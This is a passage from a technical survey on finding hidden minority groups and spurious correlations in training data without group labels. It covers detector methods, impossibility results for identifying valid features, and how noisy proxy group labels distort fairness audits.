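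$$\text{GCE}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, GCE becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, so examples lose most of their influence unless the network already classifies them correctly with confidence.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for a waterbird on water and 0.01 for a waterbird on land. Under cross-entropy, each image raises the score for "waterbird" in proportion to $1-p_y$, which is 0.10 for the image on water and 0.99 for the image on land, about ten times as much. At $q=0.5$ these values shrink to 0.095 and 0.099, and at $q=1$ the image on water raises the score about nine times as much as the image on land. Since Waterbirds has 19 waterbirds on water for every one on land, the rare images then have very little effect on the first network.

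Nam and colleagues train this biased network $f_B$ side by side with a second network $f_D$. They never draw up a list of minority examples. Each example gets a weight in the training of $f_D$ that compares the cross-entropy losses of the two networks:

$$W(x)=\frac{\ell(f_B(x),y)}{\ell(f_B(x),y)+\ell(f_D(x),y)}.$$

If $f_B$ gives the correct class of a minority example a probability of 0.05 and $f_D$ gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.81. For a majority example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04. The main setting is $q$.

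*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) turns the biased network into a yes-or-no detector by flagging an example if $p_y(x)<\tau$. With two classes and $\tau=0.5$, this flags the misclassified examples, as in Just Train Twice. A higher threshold also flags examples that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. This never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

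Lee and colleagues found that GCE alone doesn't make the first model biased enough. Even when minority examples made up only 1% of the data, the model learned some of the real task from them. Their method, BiasEnsemble, trains several biased networks for a short time, flags examples by majority vote (three out of five, for instance), and trains the final biased network without the flagged examples. Using several networks helps because a spurious feature such as gender consists of many visual cues, and one network may rely mainly on hair while another relies on lips. The user has to choose $\tau$, the number of networks and how long to train them.

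A detector trained with GCE can still be trained for too long. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) reports that a network meant to be biased reached about 90% test accuracy on Colored MNIST after ten epochs, when 5% of the training examples were minority examples. A network that has learned the digits this well makes few mistakes that could help identify the minority examples.

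Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, start from CLIP's image embeddings and remove the information about the class before they train the first model. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the CLIP text embeddings of the class names, they multiply each image embedding by

$$\Pi=I-Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z,$$

which deletes everything that lies along those text embeddings. A linear classifier on what is left has to depend more on the background. Its loss also corrects for class imbalance, which should keep ordinary waterbirds out of the error set. On Waterbirds, recall for waterbirds on land was 80.4% and precision 44.3%, compared with 78.6% and 24.1% for Just Train Twice on the same kind of network. The method needs an image-text model that represents the classes well, so it is easier to apply to birds than to rare diseases.

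### Influence and anomalies

Other detectors take the biased model but look for something other than a wrong answer. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, borrow a score from the search for mislabelled data. The self-influence of a training example $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{self}}(z)=\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta),$$

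where $\nabla_\theta\ell$ is the direction in which the example pulls the parameters and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total loss. It approximates how much the loss on an example would rise if one removed that example from the training set. Take a picture of a dog with the label "cat". The network can fit that label only by memorising the picture. Without it, the other pictures would lead the network to answer "dog", and the loss would jump.

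The plain score did badly at finding minority examples. When Jung and colleagues flagged as many examples as there were minority examples, precision was mostly below 25%. They argue that a seagull in front of a desert still looks like a seagull, so a network that has learned from other seagulls can classify it without training on that picture, and the picture's score stays low.

The remedy is to compute the score before the network has learned to recognize seagulls. Jung and colleagues train with generalized cross-entropy (GCE) for five epochs and take the 100 highest-scoring examples in each class. They do this from three random starting points and keep only the examples selected every time, which raised precision by 16% on average. To save computation, they calculate the score using only the last layer. They then fine-tune the original classifier with the flagged set. They use the same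 number of epochs and the same cut-off for every dataset, which avoids tuning, but the cut-off can't suit all of them. The Waterbirds dataset has only 56 minority examples in its waterbird class, so at least 44 of the 100 examples that each run selects from that class must be wrong.

*Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) treats minority examples as outliers among the features of a GCE-trained network. For each class, the method fits a one-class support vector machine to only the examples that the network classifies correctly, drawing a boundary around the region where most of them lie. It then uses the fitted machine to score every example in the class.

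Pastore and colleagues flag a share of each class equal to half the network's error rate in that class. If the network gets 10% of the waterbirds wrong, the 5% with the most unusual features count as minority examples. This avoids choosing a cut-off by hand, though the factor of one half is still a choice. In the second round, the flagged examples and their altered copies outnumber the rest of each batch by four to one. The method assumes that the majority makes up at least 95% of the data. If the spurious feature matched the label only 70% of the time, the other 30% of examples would be too common to be outliers.

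### Pseudo-groups and environments

Some detectors divide the examples into pseudo-groups instead of flagged and unflagged sets. In *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, Seo, Lee and Han (2021) noticed that a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA places men and women in different parts of its feature space, even without sex labels. They cluster the features within each class and use the clusters as pseudo-groups. They train the network to the end, for example for 100 epochs, because they rely on its features and not on its early mistakes.

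In the second round, every example in cluster $k$ gets the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\text{average loss in cluster }k}{\text{number of examples in cluster }k}.$$

The cluster's total weight therefore equals its average loss, regardless of how many images it contains. A cluster of 50 images with an average loss of 1.0 has ten times the total weight of a cluster of 1,000 images with an average loss of 0.1. The weights change as the second network improves. The user sets the number of clusters and how quickly the weights adapt.

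Environment inference looks for pseudo-groups in which the same features mean different things. It builds on invariant learning, a family of methods for data from several environments, such as different hospitals. A representation $\Phi(x)$ of the input is invariant if it predicts the class in the same way in each environment:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for all }h.$$

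Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) reverse this in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. They take an ordinary classifier as a fixed reference and search for the split of the training data that most violates the condition. Then they pass the two resulting environments to a method such as group DRO.

Suppose a reference classifier for Waterbirds depends only on the background. One split puts the 4,555 images where background and bird match into one environment and the 240 minority examples into the other. Among images with a land background, the share of waterbirds is then 0% in the first environment and 100% in the second, the largest possible difference.

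In practice, Creager and colleagues give each example a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ and adjust these probabilities to maximise

$$\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\|\quad\text{at }w=1.$$

$\Phi(x_i)$ is the reference classifier's scores, and $w$ multiplies all of them. The gradient is large if making the classifier more or less confident would greatly reduce its loss in that environment. More confidence reduces the loss where the background always matches the bird, and less confidence reduces it where the background never does. For the large CivilComments dataset, they used a shortcut that sorts examples by the reference classifier's confidence. The two environments turned out to be its errors and its correct answers, the same kind of split as in Just Train Twice.

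The method depends heavily on the choice of reference model. In a version of Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues flipped 25% of the class labels, which made colour a better predictor than the digit's shape. The reference model learned colour, and the method worked. The method failed when they flipped less than 10% of the labels and the reference model learned shape instead. On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference model gave better environments than a fully trained one.

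Several splits also tie for best under the criterion. On Waterbirds, splitting by class violates the condition as much as splitting by whether the background matches the bird. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) adds a penalty against environments that depend on the class alone, and its results vary less with the starting model. It is a theoretical question whether any such criterion can identify the right split without further information.

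### Training on the worst fraction

Some methods never name a group or produce a list of examples. They minimise the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, a quantity known as conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$J_\alpha(\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\in W_\alpha(\theta)}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $W_\alpha(\theta)$ contains the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss under the current parameters. A group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can't have a higher average loss than $J_\alpha$, because no set of that size does. A low $J_\alpha$ therefore protects every group that is large enough, including groups that nobody has thought of.

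Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a smoother version of this. They were concerned with services such as speech recognition, where people whom the system serves badly may stop using it, so that the next round of training data contains even fewer of them. For a smallest group of share $\alpha_{\min}$, they minimise

$$C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}+\eta,\qquad C=\sqrt{2\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Big)^2+1}$$

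over both the model and the threshold $\eta$. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ have no influence on the model, and those above it count more the worse they are.

Both objectives contain a detector, because at every step they divide the training set into examples that matter and examples that don't, as a confidence threshold would. The examples that matter correspond best to a real group when losses are similar within groups and very different between them. But a group that does well on average may also contain a few people with very high losses, and Hashimoto and colleagues warn that training may then concentrate on those people. They consider their method unsuitable for decisions on loans, crime or admissions, because the minorities it implicitly picks out may differ from the groups known to face discrimination.

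With CVaR, the set of selected examples also changes during training. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha=0.2$, which selects the 959 images with the highest loss, four times the number of minority examples. At some points in training, the selected images included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land. This is probably because the model improves on the selected examples, so their loss falls and others replace them. Just Train Twice computes its error set only once, and it worked less well when Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every ten epochs.

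All of these detectors need class labels for the training set. They differ in what they return and in what the user has to choose:

| Detector | Further inputs | Output | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | None | Flagged examples | Epochs $T$, factor $\lambda$ |
| Learning from Failure | None | A weight for each example | $q$ |
| BiasEnsemble | None | Flagged examples | Threshold $\tau$, number of networks, training time |
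| Project-Probe-Aggregate | CLIP, class names | Flagged examples, grouped by class | Wording of class names, strength of the correction in the second round |
| Self-influence | None | Top-scoring examples in each class | Epoch, number per class, number of runs |
| Anomaly detection | None | Flagged examples | $q$, settings of the support vector machine |
| Pseudo-attributes | None | Clusters within each class | Number of clusters, speed of weight changes |
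| Environment inference | Reference classifier | Probabilities for two environments | Type and training time of the reference |
| CVaR | None | No list; a new selection at each step | Fraction $\alpha$ |

### Why label errors look like minority examples

A classifier that depends on the background gives the same score to a picture of a waterbird on land and a mislabelled picture of a landbird on land. Both are labelled "waterbird", so they also have the same loss. A detector that uses only the loss therefore cannot separate them, whether it selects misclassified examples, applies a threshold, weights examples or takes the fraction with the highest loss.

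A few errors are enough to matter, because the majority is so much larger. If a share $m$ of the data are minority examples and someone flips a share $\rho$ of the labels at random, a background classifier's error set has a precision of

$$\frac{m(1-\rho)}{m(1-\rho)+(1-m)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=m$, the precision is exactly one half. In Waterbirds, flipping 5% of the labels would put about 228 mislabelled majority images into the error set, alongside 228 correctly labelled minority examples. The proportion would be worse among the flagged images labelled "waterbird", with about 53 waterbirds on land and 175 landbirds. Just Train Twice with $\lambda=100$ would then show the second network each of those landbirds a hundred times per epoch with the wrong label. At 20% label noise, precision would be 17%.

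Experiments support this. In *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), Just Train Twice did poorly even at low noise. *Contextures* (2025) tested methods like CVaR on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States, after flipping 20% of its labels, and concluded that outliers harm these methods far more than they harm ordinary training. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) changes the objective to guard against likely outliers, which made training more stable. But discarding the examples with the highest losses may also discard minority examples, and Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

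*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains why training the first model with a loss that resists label noise doesn't stop the detector from flagging mislabelled examples. Such a loss keeps the model from fitting wrong labels, so its correct predictions differ from them, and the detector counts each difference as an error. As noise increased, mislabelled majority examples came to outnumber the real minority examples among those flagged. GCE, a loss designed for noisy labels, has the same drawback.

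The two kinds of example differ in whether the label matches the bird. The label of a waterbird on land conflicts only with the background, whereas the label of a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird conflicts with both the background and the bird. A model that has learned to recognise birds can therefore tell them apart, but training such a model is the goal of debiasing. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gets around this, but it needs group labels for a small, carefully checked set of examples. It weights each training example by its influence on that set, and nearly all minority examples with a wrong class label received weights close to zero.

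## Theory: when groups can be found without labels

In environment inference, several splits of the training data can tie for best, and a better criterion would not fix this. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no algorithm can always work out which features are spurious from inputs and class labels alone, however much data it has. Below, "valid" features are those that belong to the task, such as the bird in Waterbirds. Papers also call them "invariant" or "core".

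### Two worlds with the same data

Lin and colleagues' example has a class $Y$, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Half the data come from each of two environments, and nobody recorded which example came from where. Here are two ways the data could have arisen:

| | Valid feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| World A | $X_1$, matches the class 75% of the time in both environments | $X_2$, matches 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other |
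| World B | $X_2$, matches 85% of the time in both environments | $X_1$, matches 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other |

In both worlds, $X_1$ matches the class 75% of the time on average and $X_2$ 85%, and the two features are independent within each class. So both worlds produce the same mixture: both features match in 63.75% of examples, only $X_1$ in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%.

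The minority examples differ, though. Out of 10,000 examples, World A's minority is the 1,500 where $X_2$ is wrong, World B's is the 2,500 where $X_1$ is wrong, and only 375 examples are in both. A detector gets the same input in both worlds, so it must fail in at least one. Environment labels would tell the two worlds apart, because the valid feature is the one whose match rate stays the same across environments.

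Theorem 1 generalises the example. Let $X_v$ be the valid features and $X_s$ the spurious ones. For any distribution $P(X,Y)$ mixed from several environments, with $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$, there are other features $X'_v$ and $X'_s$ such that

$$X'_v\neq X_v,\qquad X'_v\cap X_s\neq\emptyset,$$

and $(X'_v,X'_s)$, together with some random noise, generate the same $P(X,Y)$. In words, every world has a twin with identical data in which something spurious has become valid.

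The proof exchanges the features' roles. With one valid feature, the original world draws $X_v$, then a class that depends on it, then $X_s$. The twin draws $X_s$ first, then a class with probability $P(Y\mid X_s)$, then $X_v$ given both. The result is the same because any joint distribution factorises in either order:

$$P(X_v)\,P(Y\mid X_v)\,P(X_s\mid Y,X_v)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s).$$

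If there are several valid features, the proof exchanges only one of them.

The twin need not be plausible. For Waterbirds, the labels would record the habitat, 240 of them would be wrong, and someone would then have picked a bird to fit each label. Anyone who knows how Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset can rule this out, but no one could do so from the pictures and labels alone.

### When colour is the valid feature

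Lin and colleagues built both worlds out of handwritten digits. Colored MNIST is World A, with digit shape as the valid feature and colour as the spurious one. They made a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is valid and shape is spurious. In the test images of each, the spurious feature matched the class only 10% of the time. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Environment labels | Shape valid | Colour valid |
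|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the valid feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an invariant learning method, did well on both datasets with the true environment labels. Environment inference did just as well without labels when shape was the valid feature, but when colour was valid it discarded colour and scored 62 points below ordinary training. Its training accuracy was similar on the two datasets, at 72.5% and 74.0%, so it did not reveal the failure.

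### Information that restores identifiability

One remedy is an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place of a recording. Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to environments using only $Z$. Two conditions decide whether it finds the valid features. Write $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ for the lowest average loss with which one can predict the class from the given information. First, $Z$ must add nothing to the valid features, whatever the split:

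$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for all }\rho.$$

Second, for every spurious feature $X_s^k$, some split must expose it as unstable:

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0.$$

Given some milder assumptions, these two conditions are sufficient, and the method selects the wrong features if either fails. The first condition rules out any split that can depend freely on the class label. Environment inference makes such a split because it gives each training example its own weight.

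On a version of CelebA where the task was to recognise smiles and the spurious feature was sex, ordinary training had a worst test accuracy of 47.6% and environment inference 50.5%. ZIN reached 67.3% with seven other annotations, including age and glasses, but only 47.6% with one. IRM, which had the sex labels, got 75.0%. On satellite data, ZIN did better with location as $Z$ (66.1%) than with climate (62.5%). Climate helps to predict what grows somewhere, so it violates the first condition. Choosing $Z$ therefore takes some knowledge of what causes the class.

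Even true environment labels may not be enough to identify the valid features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a number $\gamma$ to measure how much the spurious features shift between environments. At $\gamma=0$, the valid features can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data. In one of their models, where the environments also vary in enough directions, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples that number. Data from two very different hospitals may therefore help more than data from ten similar ones.

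A second remedy is to assume that the network learns the spurious feature first, as in Just Train Twice and similar detectors, but this assumption failed on MCOLOR. The strength of a feature's correlation with the label isn't enough to tell whether the feature is spurious either. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how informative different features are about the label in real datasets. In RAVDESS, a dataset of acted emotion recordings, spurious visual surface features were about as informative as the task-relevant facial expressions.

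The third is to limit how correlations may vary. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study this for graphs, networks of nodes and links such as molecules. Each of their example graphs joins a valid part to a spurious part. Suppose the valid part contradicts the class in 20% of graphs in both environments, and the spurious part in 10% of graphs in one and 30% in the other. In the mixture, both parts are wrong 20% of the time, and exchanging them changes nothing. They prove that any learning algorithm must fail on one of two such sets of environments. Their way out has two assumptions:

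- Variation sufficiency: every spurious part changes its relation to the class between at least two environments, while the valid part doesn't.
- Variation consistency: the valid part is either the stronger predictor in every environment or the weaker one in every environment.

Both worlds in Lin and colleagues' counterexample satisfy variation consistency, although the paper presents this condition as resolving the counterexample. $X_2$ is the stronger predictor in every environment of both worlds, but it is spurious in World A and valid in World B. The paper's proof that its method, GALA, works needs a further condition, that splitting the data by whether an assistant model answers correctly must give two sets whose spurious parts differ. This is again an assumption about what a biased model learns.

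In experiments, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy where the spurious part was a much stronger predictor than the valid part, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training. It reached 84.3% where the valid part was stronger. But no two of the four settings were mirror images of each other, so the experiment did not test the impossible case.

### What the inferred groups must look like

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) show in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that invariant learning on pseudo-groups can fail even when the reference model used to form them depends only on spurious features. They assume that valid and spurious features are independent within each class, and derive two necessary conditions for it to succeed.

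The first is falsity exposure. No information $h(X_s)$ from the spurious features may predict the class equally well in every group, unless it doesn't predict the class at all:

$$P(Y\mid h(X_s),g)=P(Y\mid h(X_s),g')\ \text{for all }g,g'\ \Rightarrow\ P(Y\mid h(X_s))=P(Y).$$

The second, label balance, requires the classes to have the same proportions in every group:

$$\frac{P(Y=y\mid g)}{P(Y=y'\mid g)}=\frac{P(Y=y\mid g')}{P(Y=y'\mid g')}.$$

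Splitting the data into a reference model's errors and correct answers can satisfy both conditions if there is one binary spurious feature, but with two it may violate the first. For example, suppose a dataset has equally many waterbirds and landbirds, with a background that matches the bird 90% of the time and a photographer's watermark that matches it 80% of the time, independently within each class. A reference model that uses both features will follow the background whenever they disagree, so its errors are the images with the wrong background. The watermark matches the bird in 80% of the errors and 80% of the correct answers, so it looks perfectly stable across the two groups and the final classifier keeps using it.

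Chen and colleagues tested this on digits with a spurious colour and a spurious patch, where a classifier that used only the valid feature would score about 75%. When they chose models on ordinary validation data, environment inference followed by IRM scored 50.6%, the same as ordinary training, while their method, SCILL, scored 62.5%. SCILL divides the examples into layers within which the reference model's output no longer predicts the class, then reweights the classes to equal proportions.

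Label balance can fail on real data too. On MultiNLI, the ratio of two classes was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. SCILL corrects this imbalance, but its guarantee still requires a reference model that depends only on spurious features.

### Groups that leave little trace in the features

A detector that clusters images can't recover a group if its members' images barely differ from everyone else's. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured how well a network trained with group labels could predict patients' groups from medical images. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. It was 0.803 for age in skin images and at least 0.936 for race in chest X-rays.

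If the two groups are equally large and the network's scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, a network with an AUC of 0.986 can sort about 94% of patients into the correct group. With an AUC of 0.642, it can sort only about 60% correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. A detector would probably do worse because it has no group labels to learn from. However, the retina dataset was the smallest of the five, and more data might raise its AUC.

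Separability also affects whether there is a gap to find. Jones and colleagues relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on these labels and tested them on the original ones. The training labels combine the groups' different labelling habits:

$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\sum_a P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x,a)\,P_{\text{train}}(a\mid x).$$

If a network can tell from image $x$ which group $a$ the patient belongs to, it can learn to underdiagnose that group alone. If it can't, it learns one compromise for all patients, and any harm is spread evenly across groups. In the experiments, accuracy did not fall significantly where the AUC for predicting the group from the image was below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy than the other. A detector that looks for gaps between groups would miss an even loss, and so would an audit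 that does the same with perfect group labels.

### The cost of searching every group

Computing time is another limit, even when the attributes are recorded. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people, so it looks fair on each attribute even though it rejects every black woman.

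Kearns and colleagues therefore audit every group $g$ in a large class, such as all combinations of attributes. They measure a violation of demographic parity by

$$\Pr(g)\cdot\big|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1)-\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid g)\big|,$$

which gives small groups less weight. The number of combinations grows quickly, as it does for Slice Finder, but data are not the main obstacle, because the sample size needed to estimate all the rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. The difficulty is finding the worst group without trying them all.

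They prove that auditing a classifier for groups it treats unusually is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the class does, with no assumption about where the labels come from. Suppose a classifier accepts 50% of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. Someone who guesses "accepted" for members of the group and "rejected" for everybody else will be right 62% of the time. Membership in an unusually treated group therefore helps predict the classifier's decisions, and a rule that predicts those decisions better than chance picks out such a group. Since weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple combinations of attributes, auditing is too.

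Finding these groups may be easier on real data than in the worst case. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, consider features that follow a normal distribution and groups that lie on one side of a plane. If the plane passes through the centre of the data, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly worst group for any fixed tolerance. If the plane can lie anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, assuming that Learning With Errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard.

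*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that the problem becomes hard even for planes through the centre if the tolerance has to shrink at a certain rate as the number of features grows. The earlier algorithm works for a fixed tolerance, so the two results are compatible.

In practice, people search for groups with heuristics. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime in US communities, and found it effective. Hsu and colleagues object that such heuristics come with no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee matters most when the search finds nothing, because if it does find a group, anyone can check the result by counting on fresh data.

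### Finding errors without finding their cause

Detectors don't have to work on every possible dataset. The impossibility proofs allow that the detectors' assumptions may still hold on many common ones, and Lin and colleagues think this is why earlier methods succeeded. For example, colour is easier to learn than shape, and on Colored MNIST environment inference matched a method that had the true labels. It also raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8% on the satellite data, where nobody had deliberately added a shortcut.

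Still, success on benchmarks is limited evidence, because researchers often build benchmarks around an easy shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, another detector, and found that its group labels were considerably less accurate outside a simple synthetic dataset of squares.

Finding where a classifier fails requires much weaker assumptions than debiasing it. In both worlds of the two-world example, test data with correct class labels will show that a classifier that follows $X_2$ is wrong 15% of the time, always where $X_2$ doesn't match the class. But in World A the remedy is to switch to $X_1$, which lowers accuracy on the current mixture from 85% to 75% but protects the classifier if the correlation changes. In World B the same switch would discard the valid feature, and the errors are noise that no classifier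 using these two features could reduce. More test data from the same mixture won't show whether to switch, but data from a third environment might, if only one feature's match rate changes there.

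## Theory: how wrong group labels distort fairness measurement and correction

Even a detector that finds a real group will assign some examples to the wrong group. These errors affect the gap an auditor measures and any correction based on it. Most of the theory comes from a slightly easier problem, where the auditor knows which group matters but has only a proxy, such as a predicted label, because nobody recorded the true one.

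In US lending, where creditors generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, a common proxy is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula for the probability that a person with surname $s$ in area $g$ belongs to racial group $r$:

$$P(r\mid s,g)\ \propto\ P(r\mid s)\times P(g\mid r).$$

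The sign $\propto$ means the values are rescaled to add up to one over all groups. Suppose people with a certain surname are split evenly between two groups, and 2% of the first group but 0.5% of the second live in a certain area. Someone with that surname who lives in that area then has an 80% probability of belonging to the first group. An auditor who gives all such people a hard label of "first group" will be wrong about one in five of them.

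### When the mistakes are random

Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy in the true group and $b$ its accuracy on everyone else. A share $p$ of the proxy group truly belongs to the group, and a share $q$ of the rest truly doesn't, so $p$ is what detector precision measures. Assume that within each true group, the classifier is right equally often whatever the proxy. The accuracy in each proxy group is then a weighted average of $a$ and $b$, and the measured gap is

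$$[pa+(1-p)b]-[(1-q)a+qb]=(p+q-1)(a-b).$$

If $p=0.6$, $q=0.95$ and the true gap is 20 points, the auditor measures a gap of 11 points. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved that violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity shrink by a factor of the same form. For equal opportunity, $p$ and $q$ refer only to people whose true outcome is favourable.

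An accurate proxy can still hide much of the gap. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 belong to a group, and a predictor correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members. It flags 90 members and 90 non-members, so $p$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.988, and a true gap of 20 points is measured as 9.8. If the two groups were equally large, the measured gap would be 16 points. Because $p$ and $q$ depend on the group's share of the population, their values from one population can't simply be reused in another.

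Low recall distorts the measured gap only slightly if the group is rare. In the earlier waterbird example, with a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 75%, the auditor would measure 36% of the true gap. Raising recall to 100% at the same precision would increase this only to 37.5%. The members the detector misses matter much more for debiasing.

The measured gap between groups also depends on how the predictor's mistakes are split between them. Suppose a predictor assigns 40 people to the wrong group, out of two groups of 100. If it makes 20 mistakes in each group, the measured gap is 60% of the true gap, but if all 40 are in one group, it is 71%. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) shows that in some cases the best predictor for measuring the gap is the one with the most unequal errors across groups.

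With more than two groups, the estimate for each proxy group is an average of the true groups' values, weighted by their shares of that proxy group. People wrongly placed in a proxy group often come from the majority, so the estimates shrink towards the majority's value, as Xin and colleagues show. Using group probabilities instead of hard labels can help. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on census data with recorded race. For the racial comparison that the proxy could identify best, it reports an income gap of 0.034 from the probabilities (standard error 0.017) and 0.028 from the true labels. The method needs well-calibrated probabilities, which an off-the-shelf proxy may not provide.

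Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, express the same shrinkage as an error. For two groups and random mistakes, they show that the measured gap is off by at most

$$(2-p-q)\times\text{true gap},$$

which is 9 points in the first example. They advise trusting a proxy only if it is accurate and the true gap is small. This is awkward advice, since people usually audit a classifier because they suspect a large gap.

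Zhu and colleagues predicted race from last names in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. The fairness gap measured with the predicted labels was as small as 0.02 where the true gap exceeded 0.10. The predicted labels also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when the opposite was true. With two groups, random labeling mistakes would shrink both models' gaps by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged, so the mistakes were probably related to the models' predictions.

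### When the mistakes depend on the errors

Detectors that look for errors violate the assumption of random mistakes by design. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 examples, spread evenly over all real groups. A detector flags 100 examples, including 50 of the errors. Accuracy is 50% among the flagged examples and 850/900, or 94.4%, among the rest. The auditor measures a gap of 44 points even though no real group is worse off. The formula for random mistakes would give a gap of zero for any $p$ and $q$.

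Testing on fresh data can expose this false group if the detector assigns new examples to groups using only their features. If the features don't predict the errors, accuracy in the slice will return to about 90%. But a detector like Just Train Twice, which flags the errors themselves, would again produce a set full of errors.

Proxies built without using a classifier's errors can have related problems. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. The race proxy's mistakes varied with an area's racial composition and wealth, and remained correlated with the part of the premium that the control variables didn't explain. Such a correlation can make an audit understate or exaggerate the true disparity, depending on its direction.

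The most accurate possible proxy can even report the largest possible gap where there is none, as Awasthi and colleagues proved. Take 400 invented loan applicants and a classifier that accepts everyone with a full-time job. There are two ways in which sex could be related to the rest of the data:

| | Would repay: men | Would repay: women | Would default: men | Would default: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
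| World A, full-time job | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| World A, no full-time job | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| World B, full-time job | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| World B, no full-time job | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In both worlds, the best guess is that people with full-time jobs are men and everyone else is a woman, which is right for 300 of the 400 people. Among those who would repay, the classifier accepts everyone guessed to be a man and rejects everyone guessed to be a woman, so the gap appears to be 100 percentage points. The true gap is also 100 points in World B, but it is zero in World A, where the classifier accepts half of the men and half of the women who would repay.

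The two worlds also have the same number of people of each sex with full-time jobs, and the same number of people with full-time jobs who would repay. An auditor with one dataset on jobs and sex and another on jobs and repayment therefore cannot tell the two worlds apart. Awasthi and colleagues prove more generally that no useful estimate of the true gap is possible without some data that contain features, outcomes and groups together.

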